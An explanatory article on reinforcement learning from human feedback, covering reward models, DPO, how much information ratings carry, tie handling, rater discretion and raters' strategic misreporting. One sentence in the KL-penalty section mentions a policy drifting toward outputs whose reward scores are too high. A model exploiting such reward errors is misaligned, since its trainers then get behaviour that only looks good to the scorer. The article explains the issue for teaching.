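# Withheld, noisy and delayed feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback

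## How does a rating become a training signal, and how much information does it carry?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they want behaviour that people can recognise but cannot write down as a rule, such as a helpful answer or a backflip by a simulated robot. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. A chess program can take its reward from the result of the game. Nobody has a formula for the quality of a letter of condolence, so in RLHF the reward has to come indirectly from people who read two letters and pick one.

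The *rater* is the person who judges the outputs or, in much recent work, another model standing in for that person. The *policy* is the rule the model uses to choose its output, and training changes this rule. A language model writes text one small piece (a *token*) at a time, and its policy is set by its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each next token is. Developers fit a separate model, the *reward model*, to raters' past judgements and use it to score new outputs without asking a rater each time.

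*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its present form. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and chose the better clip. Each choice took three to five seconds, and they spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each experiment. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and a reward model scored the rest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, with about 40 contractors as raters. The result, InstructGPT, was the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

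RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised September 2026) divides the training that follows pretraining on web text into three kinds: imitation of example answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning with *verifiable* rewards, where a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Leading models go through many rounds of these. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe used about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs and only some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, relies much more on verifiable rewards, but its developers still used preference-based reward models in the last stage. Raters' judgements are still used for qualities that no program can check, which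 Lambert describes as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify.

### From one choice to a score

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of inflation for a ten-year-old. The model writes two answers, A and B. A rater reads both and picks A. That single choice is all that the rater contributes at this point. (Christiano and colleagues also accepted "equally good", which they recorded as half a vote for each clip, and "unable to compare", in which case they left the pair out of the data.)

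To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every output an underlying reward r and makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When the two rewards are equal, the rater picks A half the time. The rater picks A 75% of the time when A's reward is higher by 1.1, and 90% of the time when it is higher by 2.2. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

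The reward model usually starts life as a copy of the language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers then train it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all comparisons,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 1.0. Under the formula, a rater then has a 35% chance of picking A. The rater did pick A, so the loss is fairly high (1.04, using natural logs), and training pushes A's score up and B's down. If A had already been ahead by 2 points, the loss would have been 0.13 and the push less than a fifth as strong. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns whatever features of text are associated with being picked.

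Ouyang and colleagues sped up collection by having each rater rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. They split each ranking into pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by raters outside that group. The raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so a reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as a second rater would.

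### From the score to behaviour

With a reward model in hand, the developers no longer need a rater for each output. They give the policy a prompt x, let it write an answer y, score the answer, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity that they maximise has two parts:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second part is a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become and averages it over the answers the new policy writes. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, already includes this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that it is needed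 because a reward model's scores are unreliable outside the range of outputs it learned from. Without the penalty, a policy can move toward outputs whose scores are too high, or collapse onto a handful of answers that score well.

This objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. If answers A and B start out equally likely and A scores one point higher, raters would choose A about 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. With β at 1, the trained policy also favors A over B 73% of the time, or by 2.7 to 1. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. A small β can therefore turn a mild majority preference among raters into a near-universal habit in the model, and it magnifies a one-point error in the reward model by the same amount. Real training runs stop well short of the exact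 solution, but they move the policy toward it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges this solution to express the reward in terms of the best policy. An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. That term cancels in the reward-model loss, so developers can train the language model directly on the raters' choices without building a separate reward model.

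In RLHF, the score normally goes to the training program, which uses it to compute a small change to the model's weights. The score does not appear in the text the model reads, and the model has no record of past scores to consult later. (A developer can paste a score into a prompt, and a model may well respond to it, but that is a different procedure.) Saying that a model has "learned about its own performance" through RLHF therefore means that its behaviour has changed. Testing is needed to find out whether that change includes any usable estimate of how good its answers are.

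Lambert gives an example of such a change in *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his textbook. He asked two versions of a Tülu 3 model what RLHF is, one from before preference tuning and one from after tuning with a form of DPO. The earlier version replied with four plain paragraphs. The later one gave similar content in a longer answer with numbered points, bold headings and lists of applications and challenges. Lambert's explanation is that many people, judging quickly, find longer and more complete answers more helpful or trustworthy. The later model's answer reflects that preference even though its prompt did not mention it.

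### What comparisons can reveal

Suppose raters see everything that matters, choose exactly according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and provide unlimited comparisons. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what one could then recover about the reward. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate the result more simply in Proposition 3.1, which says that the choice probabilities determine the *return* of every course of action (its total reward) up to a single constant added to all of them.

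The argument is short. The logistic function never gives the same probability for two different gaps, so one can run it in reverse. If raters choose A over B 75% of the time, A's return is 1.1 higher. If they choose B over C 90% of the time, B's is 2.2 higher than C's. Setting C at zero puts B at 2.2 and A at 3.3, and further comparisons place every other option on the same scale. (The formula in Lang and colleagues also contains a number for how sharply raters respond to a difference. The calculation takes that number as known; without it, the unit of the scale would be open too.)

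Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the return scale. Returns of 3.3, 2.2 and 0 predict the same choices as returns of 103.3, 102.2 and 100, or of −6.7, −7.8 and −10. Three excellent answers can therefore produce the same data as three terrible ones, and comparisons can't establish whether even the optimal policy is any good. But adding a constant to every return doesn't change the ranking, so Lang and colleagues conclude that, under full observation, comparisons determine which policy is optimal.

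With language models, comparisons leave more than one constant unknown, because raters compare answers to the same prompt and each prompt has its own constant. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. The comparisons therefore don't establish that a poem and a piece of medical advice are equally good when a reward model scores both 3. Developers have to choose a zero point, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their raters averaged zero. They also had raters grade answers on a scale from 1 to 7, which gives some information about absolute quality, but they used those grades to evaluate finished models, and the reward-model loss has no term for them.

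Skalse and colleagues make the more surprising point that a perfectly consistent rater would reveal less than a noisy one. If a rater always prefers A to B and B to C, we learn the order but not the distances, so B might be nearly as good as A or barely better than C. Noisy raters choose less consistently the closer two options are in value, so their inconsistency shows how far apart the options are. These distances matter when outcomes are uncertain. To choose between a guaranteed B and an equal chance of A or C, an agent needs to know whether B is closer in value to A or to C, which can't be determined from the order alone.

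The result is best read as an upper limit on what comparisons can reveal. Learning exact choice probabilities requires showing raters the same pair many times, and Skalse and colleagues stress that their conclusion depends very heavily on the precise form of the noise. Real raters depart from that form. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, raters pick the better option at most 95% of the time, which a learner applying the plain formula would interpret as a gap of 2.9, however large the true gap.

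### How many bits one comparison carries

The ceiling concerns endless data. One can also ask how much a single choice is worth, and information theory offers a unit for it. One bit is what one gains from the true answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Let the question be whether A is better than B, with even odds at the outset, and let the rater be right with probability q. The information in the rater's choice is then

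1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

A rater who always picks the better of two outputs supplies 1 bit per comparison, and one who picks at random supplies 0. The information drops quickly as accuracy falls below 100%. A rater who is right 75% of the time supplies about 0.19 bits, and one who is right 90% of the time supplies about 0.53. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those accuracies correspond to score gaps of 1.1 and 2.2 between the two outputs, so doubling the gap from 1.1 to 2.2 nearly triples the information in the rater's choice. Close comparisons, including many between two competent answers, carry very little information.

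The agreement figures of Ouyang and colleagues give a rough estimate of how accurate real raters are. If each comparison has one right answer and raters err independently and equally often, 72.6% agreement implies that a single rater is right about 84% of the time, so each rating carries about 0.36 bits. Both assumptions are doubtful. Raters may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement overstates their accuracy, or they may want different things, in which case there is no one right answer.

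A rating also carries the most information when the learner thinks A and B are equally likely to be better. If the learner already has good grounds to put A's chances at 90%, a rating from someone who is right 75% of the time adds only about 0.07 bits. This is a reason to choose carefully which pairs to show. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, but found that this made results worse in some tasks. This may be because their measure of uncertainty was, as they say, crude, or because people are often close to guessing on the pairs where reward models disagree.

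Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but the information in them overlaps. Nine answers can be ordered in only 362,880 ways, so even a flawless ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, or about half a bit per pair. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if each were a separate piece of evidence, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together. Their reward-model data covered 33,000 prompts. Even if every prompt had come with nine perfectly ranked answers, the rankings would have carried only about 76 kilobytes of information, for a reward model with 6 billion weights. Most of what such a model uses to tell a good answer from a bad one must therefore come from its earlier training on text, and the raters' choices select among distinctions it could already make.

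That small amount of information also has to cover a whole answer. In the standard set-up, a response of several hundred tokens receives one score, and as Lambert explains, training treats all its tokens as a single action. If A won because of one good example in its third sentence, neither the rater's choice nor the score identifies that sentence, and only many further comparisons can separate the example's effect from that of everything else in A.

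### Where information drops out

Each step between the model's output and the change in its weights can lose some of this information. The rater may not have seen what the model did. In an example from Lang and colleagues, people who press the thumbs-up button under a ChatGPT answer have not seen the web pages that the model drew on. A rater may also form a view but not report it. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and a person giving live feedback to an agent may just stay silent. Or the report may be wrong because the rater was rushed or tired, or had an interest in the outcome, and the loss function counts a careless click the same as a considered choice.

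Raters can also lack information because they judge an output before its consequences have happened. Early in their project, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text.

A judgement or score may also never reach the learner. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues deliberately hid the game score from the agent, which learned only from contractors' comparisons of short clips. The researchers used the score to measure how well the agent played.

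## How much freedom do raters have in what they report?

Raters can tell the learner only what the rating form lets them record. Suppose a rater thinks that answer A is slightly clearer than B, that both miss the point, and that the prompt was confusing. On a form with two buttons, the rater can report only a preference for A. Raters also have to decide for themselves what "better" means when their instructions conflict or don't cover the case. This latitude is *rater discretion*, and Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*.

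### What the form has room for

The most common format is the forced choice, in which the rater must pick A or B. This provides the chosen and rejected answers that the reward-model loss needs. But raters with no preference must still pick one, and the data doesn't distinguish their picks from firm preferences. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. When other researchers trained ten reward models on the dataset, the average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.0027.

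A graded form lets the rater report how much better the preferred answer is. The standard loss has no term for this grade, so the developer has to find a use for it. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who used the grade to filter pairs for DPO. They kept only pairs marked "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs with similar answers. A variant of DPO makes fuller use of grades by requiring the preferred answer to lead by a set amount, which can be larger when raters reported a bigger difference.

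A tie option lets raters say that neither answer is better. Raters often use it where they rate voluntarily. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models, roughly 30–40% of votes are ties. But a tie can mean that both answers are good, that both are bad, or that the user didn't read them closely.

A rater who reports "cannot judge" isn't claiming that the answers are equal. Christiano and colleagues recorded these two judgments separately and dropped only the pairs that raters couldn't compare. Buyl and colleagues describe a related rule in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, under which a pair counts as invalid data if both answers are unhelpful. This rule discards valuable information, because the rater's judgment that both answers are unhelpful is about absolute quality, which comparisons don't capture.

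Skipping removes the whole item. When Ouyang and colleagues told raters to skip very unclear tasks, they avoided collecting guesses, but they also tilted the data towards requests that raters found clear. Users still send unclear requests, and the reward model then has fewer examples of how to handle them. (A skip in a labelling queue also differs from a trainer's silence while watching an agent act, which may itself be a kind of verdict.)

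Written comments give raters the most freedom. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists critiques and notes on individual rules among the forms that preference data can take. In a comment, a rater can explain that response A won because of the example in its third sentence, which a bare choice can't show. But the pairwise loss doesn't use comments, so they don't affect the policy unless the developer converts them into labels or trains another model on them, though they may still be useful to the staff who read them.

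Raters may not use an option they are given, particularly when the rater is a model. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a judge of Chatbot Arena answers. The model called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions, including cases where both answers were poor, so a developer who replaces people with such a judge effectively returns to forced choice. GPT-4.1 also picked the opposite winner from the human voter 1,102 times, compared with 817 for a method that scored answers by the pieces of essential information they contained.

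### Why a tie is informative

A tie names no winner, but it's evidence that the gap between two answers is small. The statisticians Rao and Kupper made this precise in 1967. They assumed that a judge who can't perceive a difference above some threshold declares a tie, which changes the Bradley–Terry formula to

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θ e^r(B))

The probability of preferring B has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The parameter θ, which is at least 1, sets how readily raters call ties. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. At θ = 3, raters call a tie 50% of the time when two answers are equally good, 40% when their scores differ by 1.1, 21% when they differ by 2.2, and 9% when they differ by 3.3. A tie therefore doesn't tell the learner which answer is better, but it is good evidence that their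 scores should be close.

Liu and colleagues used this formula to calculate what happens when the form has no tie button. With a true gap of 1.1 and θ = 3, raters who have a tie button would pick A 50% of the time, B 10% of the time, and a tie 40% of the time. Without the button, if undecided raters pick at random, A gets 70% and B gets 30%. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, 70% corresponds to a gap of 0.85, so the learned gap is nearly a quarter too small. The learned gap is also too small when the true gap is larger, but by at most 0.51 at this θ.

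The answers stay in the same order, but the gaps between their scores change. This matters because training weighs a higher score against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues derive a correction, but it needs a value for θ, which can't be estimated from forced choices because they don't record how often raters would have called a tie. They had no human data with ties to test the correction on, so they had language models label the ties.

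Discarding ties causes a different problem. Chen and colleagues had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They treated the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. When they added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, labelling the slightly higher scorer as the winner, the translations got worse. This supports the usual practice of dropping such pairs, but the decline may well have come from labelling a winner, which a forced choice would also have done. With a version of DPO based on Rao and Kupper's formula, they could include the tied pairs without losing quality, and the model stayed closer to its starting point.

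The more telling result concerns tied pairs that the models had not trained on. A model that had learned only from clear pairs gave these an average reward gap of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. It strongly favoured one of two nearly identical translations, more or less at random. After tie-aware training, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3. The clear pairs contained no examples of a small difference, so the first model had little reason to produce one. (These ties came from automatic scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method copes with ties that people declare for other reasons.)

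But some evidence favors dropping "equal" labels. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms on comparisons made by Google's Gemini. Dropping the "equal" labels raised the success rate on all four tasks, by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points, although the error ranges overlapped. The largest gain came on the task with the most "equal" labels (about 36%). However, Gemini received only three frames from each clip, so many of those labels may have meant that the frames didn't show the difference. If so, they really meant "cannot judge", and training on them as evidence of equality would do harm.

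Two studies of how to rank models, rather than train them, also discard ties. Arena-style rating systems usually treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, left out those updates and found that the ratings predicted later votes, including draws, better by a relative 0.5–3%, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. Draws were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective, but hardly more likely when the two models' ratings were close. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, discards ties because they don't help establish which model is better, but finds that they do become more common where the preference between two models is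 weak.

I don't think either result is a reason to drop ties from reward-model data.

Both concern the gap between two models, whereas a reward model scores individual answers. If a strong model and a weak one both name the capital of Peru, a draw correctly shows that their answers are close in quality but gives almost no evidence about the models.

### Measuring discretion

Even a perfect form leaves open what the rater should prefer. Buyl and colleagues approach this by taking a list of principles and asking, for each pair of answers, which answer each principle favours. A principle can also favour neither. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

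- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and no principle favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours A and at least one favours B.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

In Buyl and colleagues' example of conflict, one answer suggests taking an aspirin, which is more helpful, and the other suggests seeing a doctor, which better fits a principle of referring people to experts. The rater has to decide which principle takes priority. Under indifference, the principles don't guide the rater's choice. Buyl and colleagues argue that under consensus the rater has nothing to decide, so they call a choice against the consensus *arbitrary*. Their arbitrariness measure is the share of consensus pairs on which a rater who expressed a preference chose the answer that went against the principles.

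They applied this to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF (2,354 test pairs) and to PKU-SafeRLHF (16,422). The 21 principles, which include "be helpful", "avoid racism and sexism" and "protect free speech", came from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered principles for chatbots from the public. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the responses on each principle separately and could answer that neither fitted it better. The researchers also swapped the order of the responses and excluded the few pairs where this changed the verdict.

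Principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. Where they agreed, human raters went against them 28.9% of the time on HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF. Picking at random would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues' raters, working on different data, disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons.

Buyl and colleagues also used the conflicts to rank the principles. They counted how often the rater sided with each principle against each of the others, then fitted a priority score to every principle, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. On HH-RLHF, raters didn't side with any principle every time, but they gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom, which makes sense for data about avoiding harm.

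The disagreement between two raters is the share of pairs of principles that they ranked in opposite order. Identical rankings give 0%, reversed rankings give 100%, and unrelated rankings average about 50%. The table gives both measures for people and for several models.

| Rater | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU-SafeRLHF | Ranking differs from human raters', HH-RLHF | Ranking differs from human raters', PKU-SafeRLHF |
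|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model, Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model, Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
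| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on each dataset copied the human ranking fairly well, but the language models they then trained against those reward models didn't. RLHF barely changed the language models' figures, and the small changes were mostly away from the human ranking and within the margin of error. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass human discretion on to a language model.

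That conclusion goes further than the test allows. RLHF changes which answers a model writes, but Buyl and colleagues measured a model's preferences by showing it two finished answers and asking which was better. A model could have learned to write the way raters like without getting better at this separate task. The Llama-3 result also looks odd because the model went against the consensus two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance. The prompt may not have suited so small a model.

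### How arbitrary is an "arbitrary" choice?

The consensus in this study is GPT-4o's reading of the principles. GPT-4o went against it less than 1% of the time, which Buyl and colleagues note is expected, since the model is being graded against its own judgements. Some of those judgements are hard to follow. In one of their examples, a user says that some people will always be rich and others poor. One reply distinguishes inequality of wealth from inequality of opportunity, and the other asks whether the user thinks social classes are inevitable. GPT-4o judged that the second reply better followed the principle against giving official professional advice, although neither reply gives any. That one judgement turned a consensus into a conflict. A judgement like this can also create a consensus, because it is enough for one principle to favour a reply if the other 20 favour neither.

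The raters had also never seen the list of 21 principles, which doesn't mention length or organisation, although a judge might read them into "be helpful". When a rater rejected an answer because it was long-winded or badly organised, the measure counts that choice as arbitrary even though the rater had a reason.

PKU-SafeRLHF's instructions may even have required some choices against the consensus. The dataset has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and raters were told to judge helpfulness purely on quality, clarity and relevance. Many of the 21 principles are about harm, which raters had to ignore when judging helpfulness. The helpfulness labels went against the consensus 20.0% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the safety labels.

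The reward models give a hint about how much of the human disagreement with the consensus was carelessness. Random slips have no pattern to learn, so a reward model fitted to tens of thousands of choices should largely average them out. The reward models' preferences still differed from the consensus on about 22% of HH-RLHF pairs, not far below the human 28.9%. This suggests that raters consistently preferred something that the principles don't cover. The evidence is limited because the reward models predicted only 75% of the human choices, and some of the 22% will be their own errors. Checking whether the models and the raters differed from the consensus on the same pairs would help to separate these errors from consistent rater preferences.

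So 28.9% is best read as how often raters departed from GPT-4o's application of one particular list. The list would be a poor description of what the raters taught, but they may still have had reasons for their choices.

### What developers tell raters

Anthropic gave raters very little guidance for HH-RLHF. In a passage that Buyl and colleagues quote, its researchers say they "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" to define helpfulness and harmfulness. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be worth about as much as a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering.

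OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT were more detailed but still left raters some discretion. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more in most cases. They made an exception for an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the task wasn't in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. Raters had to decide what counted as "much more" and "slightly", and were told to use their best judgement beyond these rules.

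OpenAI also limited raters' discretion through hiring. One of its four criteria for selecting raters was how well they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. This can make labels more consistent without longer written instructions, but it also makes the researchers' unwritten preferences part of the standard for labeling.

PKU-SafeRLHF gave its raters tighter rules. Its labels cover 19 categories of harm, and an answer that is safe in all of them must rank above one that is unsafe in any. Its raters went against the consensus half as often as those of HH-RLHF, as one would expect if explicit rules give raters less discretion. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

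### How much discretion should raters have?

The basic argument for discretion is that no set of rules covers every case. Buyl and colleagues explain that adding principles doesn't solve this, because a new principle will apply to pairs the others didn't cover but will also contradict some of the others. Narrower principles contradict each other less, but leave more pairs uncovered. Legal theorists have long made a similar point about judges. Ronald Dworkin argued that principles, unlike rules, have weight and need balancing against one another, and Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, argued that the rule of law itself requires some discretion.

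Having a model apply the principles doesn't avoid the problem either. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model rate answers against written principles, each comparison originally used one principle drawn at random from the list. The model therefore never weighed two conflicting principles against each other, and which one it applied to a given pair of answers depended on chance.

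The argument for limiting discretion is that nobody can tell afterwards what raters taught the model. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who reports feeling tired. One answer offers reassurance and recommends rest, another says to see a doctor, and a third lists possible causes, including a brain tumour. Raters will choose differently depending on whether they put keeping the user calm, expert advice or accuracy first, and the data will contain only their choices. If the trained model later sends everyone with a headache to the doctor, the developer can't tell from the data whether raters wanted that or disliked the alternatives they saw.

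Judges have discretion too, but they usually have to give reasons, and higher courts can overturn them. Raters' choices have neither safeguard, and training can spread them across millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues therefore want datasets to record the reasons for discretionary choices, and developers to publish measures of discretion alongside their models. They haven't tested whether this would improve the models, and writing reasons would slow down rating, which depends on quick comparisons. A developer could limit the delay by asking for reasons only where principles conflict, which in their data was at most a fifth of pairs. Reasons would also make it easier to question a suspicious pattern of choices, because without them a rater who deliberately misreports looks much like one with unusual taste.

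## Can raters steer a model by misreporting, and can payment rules prevent it?

Raters may misreport to influence how the finished model behaves, or to earn their pay with less effort. A rater who wants a blunter chatbot could always pick the blunter answer, even when they think the gentler one is better. One who cares only about pay could click without reading. A developer can respond to steering by changing how it combines reports, and to clicking without reading by changing how it pays for them.

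### Steering by exaggeration

Suppose three raters are choosing a setting for a model, such as how formal its answers should be, on an open-ended scale. They want 2, 4 and 9. If they report truthfully and the developer takes the average, the result is 5. But if the third rater knows what the others reported, that rater can raise the average to their preferred 9 by reporting 21.

If the developer takes the median (the middle report), the result is 4, and it stays at 4 when the third rater reports 21. That rater can move the median only by reporting a number below 4, and the first rater only by reporting one above 4. Either change would make the result worse for the rater who made it. The second rater already has the result they want, so nobody gains by lying.

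This protection can have a cost, because the median doesn't depend on how far away the other raters are. If a rater's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from what they wanted, the group's total is 26 at a setting of 5 and 29 at a setting of 4. (If it grows in simple proportion to the distance, the median does better, by 7 to 8.)

RLHF raters choose between answers instead of scoring them, but they can still exaggerate a preference by choosing the answers they favor more often than their real preferences would lead them to. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who finds warm answers better by 1.1 picks them 75% of the time. If the same rater picks them 90% of the time, the implied gap doubles to 2.2.

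*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of misreporting. In its model, each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and only the rater knows the weights. A strategic rater chooses according to false weights instead of their true ones. A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can expect to like the resulting policy better by doing this, whatever the other raters report. It is ε-strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain more than ε by doing so.

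The simplest example has two raters and two answers, scored on two features, say concision and warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on concision and 0 on warmth. Rater 1 values only concision and rater 2 only warmth. If both are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so a method that adds up the raters' rewards trains the model to write A. Now suppose rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like concision. A's reported value to rater 1 falls from 0.5 to 0, so B has the higher total and the model writes B. Rater 1's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to make the least satisfied rater as satisfied as possible.

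One liar can do much more damage than this. In the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct, every rater but one values something that only answer A offers. The remaining rater very slightly prefers B, which also has a lot of a feature nobody cares about. By claiming to care intensely about that feature, this rater gets the model to write B, and the group loses almost all the value it could have had. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because it only makes the learner's estimate of the false weights more precise.

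The example depends on the honest raters having weak preferences. With k raters, each honest rater cares only 1/(k − 1) as strongly as the method allows, so a single report at full strength just outweighs theirs combined. If the honest raters also cared strongly, this particular lie would fail.

### Why ordinary RLHF resembles a Borda count

Both of those methods keep track of differences between raters, whereas standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's pooled choices. As Kleine Buening and colleagues note, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that this pooling implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it.

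In the simplest case, every rater compares every pair. An answer's Borda score is then the number of comparisons it wins, and fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the pooled choices ranks the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. An answer's learned score therefore depends on how it fares against all the alternatives, including poor ones that the trained model would never write.

Suppose raters 1 and 2 both rank four answers A, B, C, D, and rater 3 ranks them B, C, D, A. Across all three raters, B wins the most pairwise comparisons, even though two of the three prefer A to B. Rater 1 can make A win the most instead by falsely claiming that C and D are both better than B.

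| Answer | Wins if all are honest | Wins if rater 1 lies about B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

A now comes first, as rater 1 wanted. Neither of rater 1's two lies was about A, so a developer who checked all of rater 1's judgements of the winning answer would find them honest.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that collecting feedback is a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules that still work when participants pursue their own interests. On this view, the developer has to account for manipulation when choosing which pairs to show raters and how to combine their answers.

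### What protection costs

Any strategyproof method is limited in how well it can perform. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a voting rule can choose among three or more options, and voters may rank them in any order, some voter will sometimes gain by lying unless the rule always follows the same voter. Kleine Buening and colleagues translate voting problems into RLHF problems and show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction.

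Choosing at random whose preferences to follow doesn't avoid the limit. Suppose ten colleagues are choosing a restaurant, and each has a different favourite, but they all share a second choice they like almost as much. That second choice would give the group nearly ten times the satisfaction of any one person's favourite. If they draw a name and follow that person's wishes, nobody has a reason to lie, but the group always ends up at someone's favourite. When the colleagues broadly agree, the same lottery reduces their satisfaction only slightly, so 1/k doesn't indicate typical performance.

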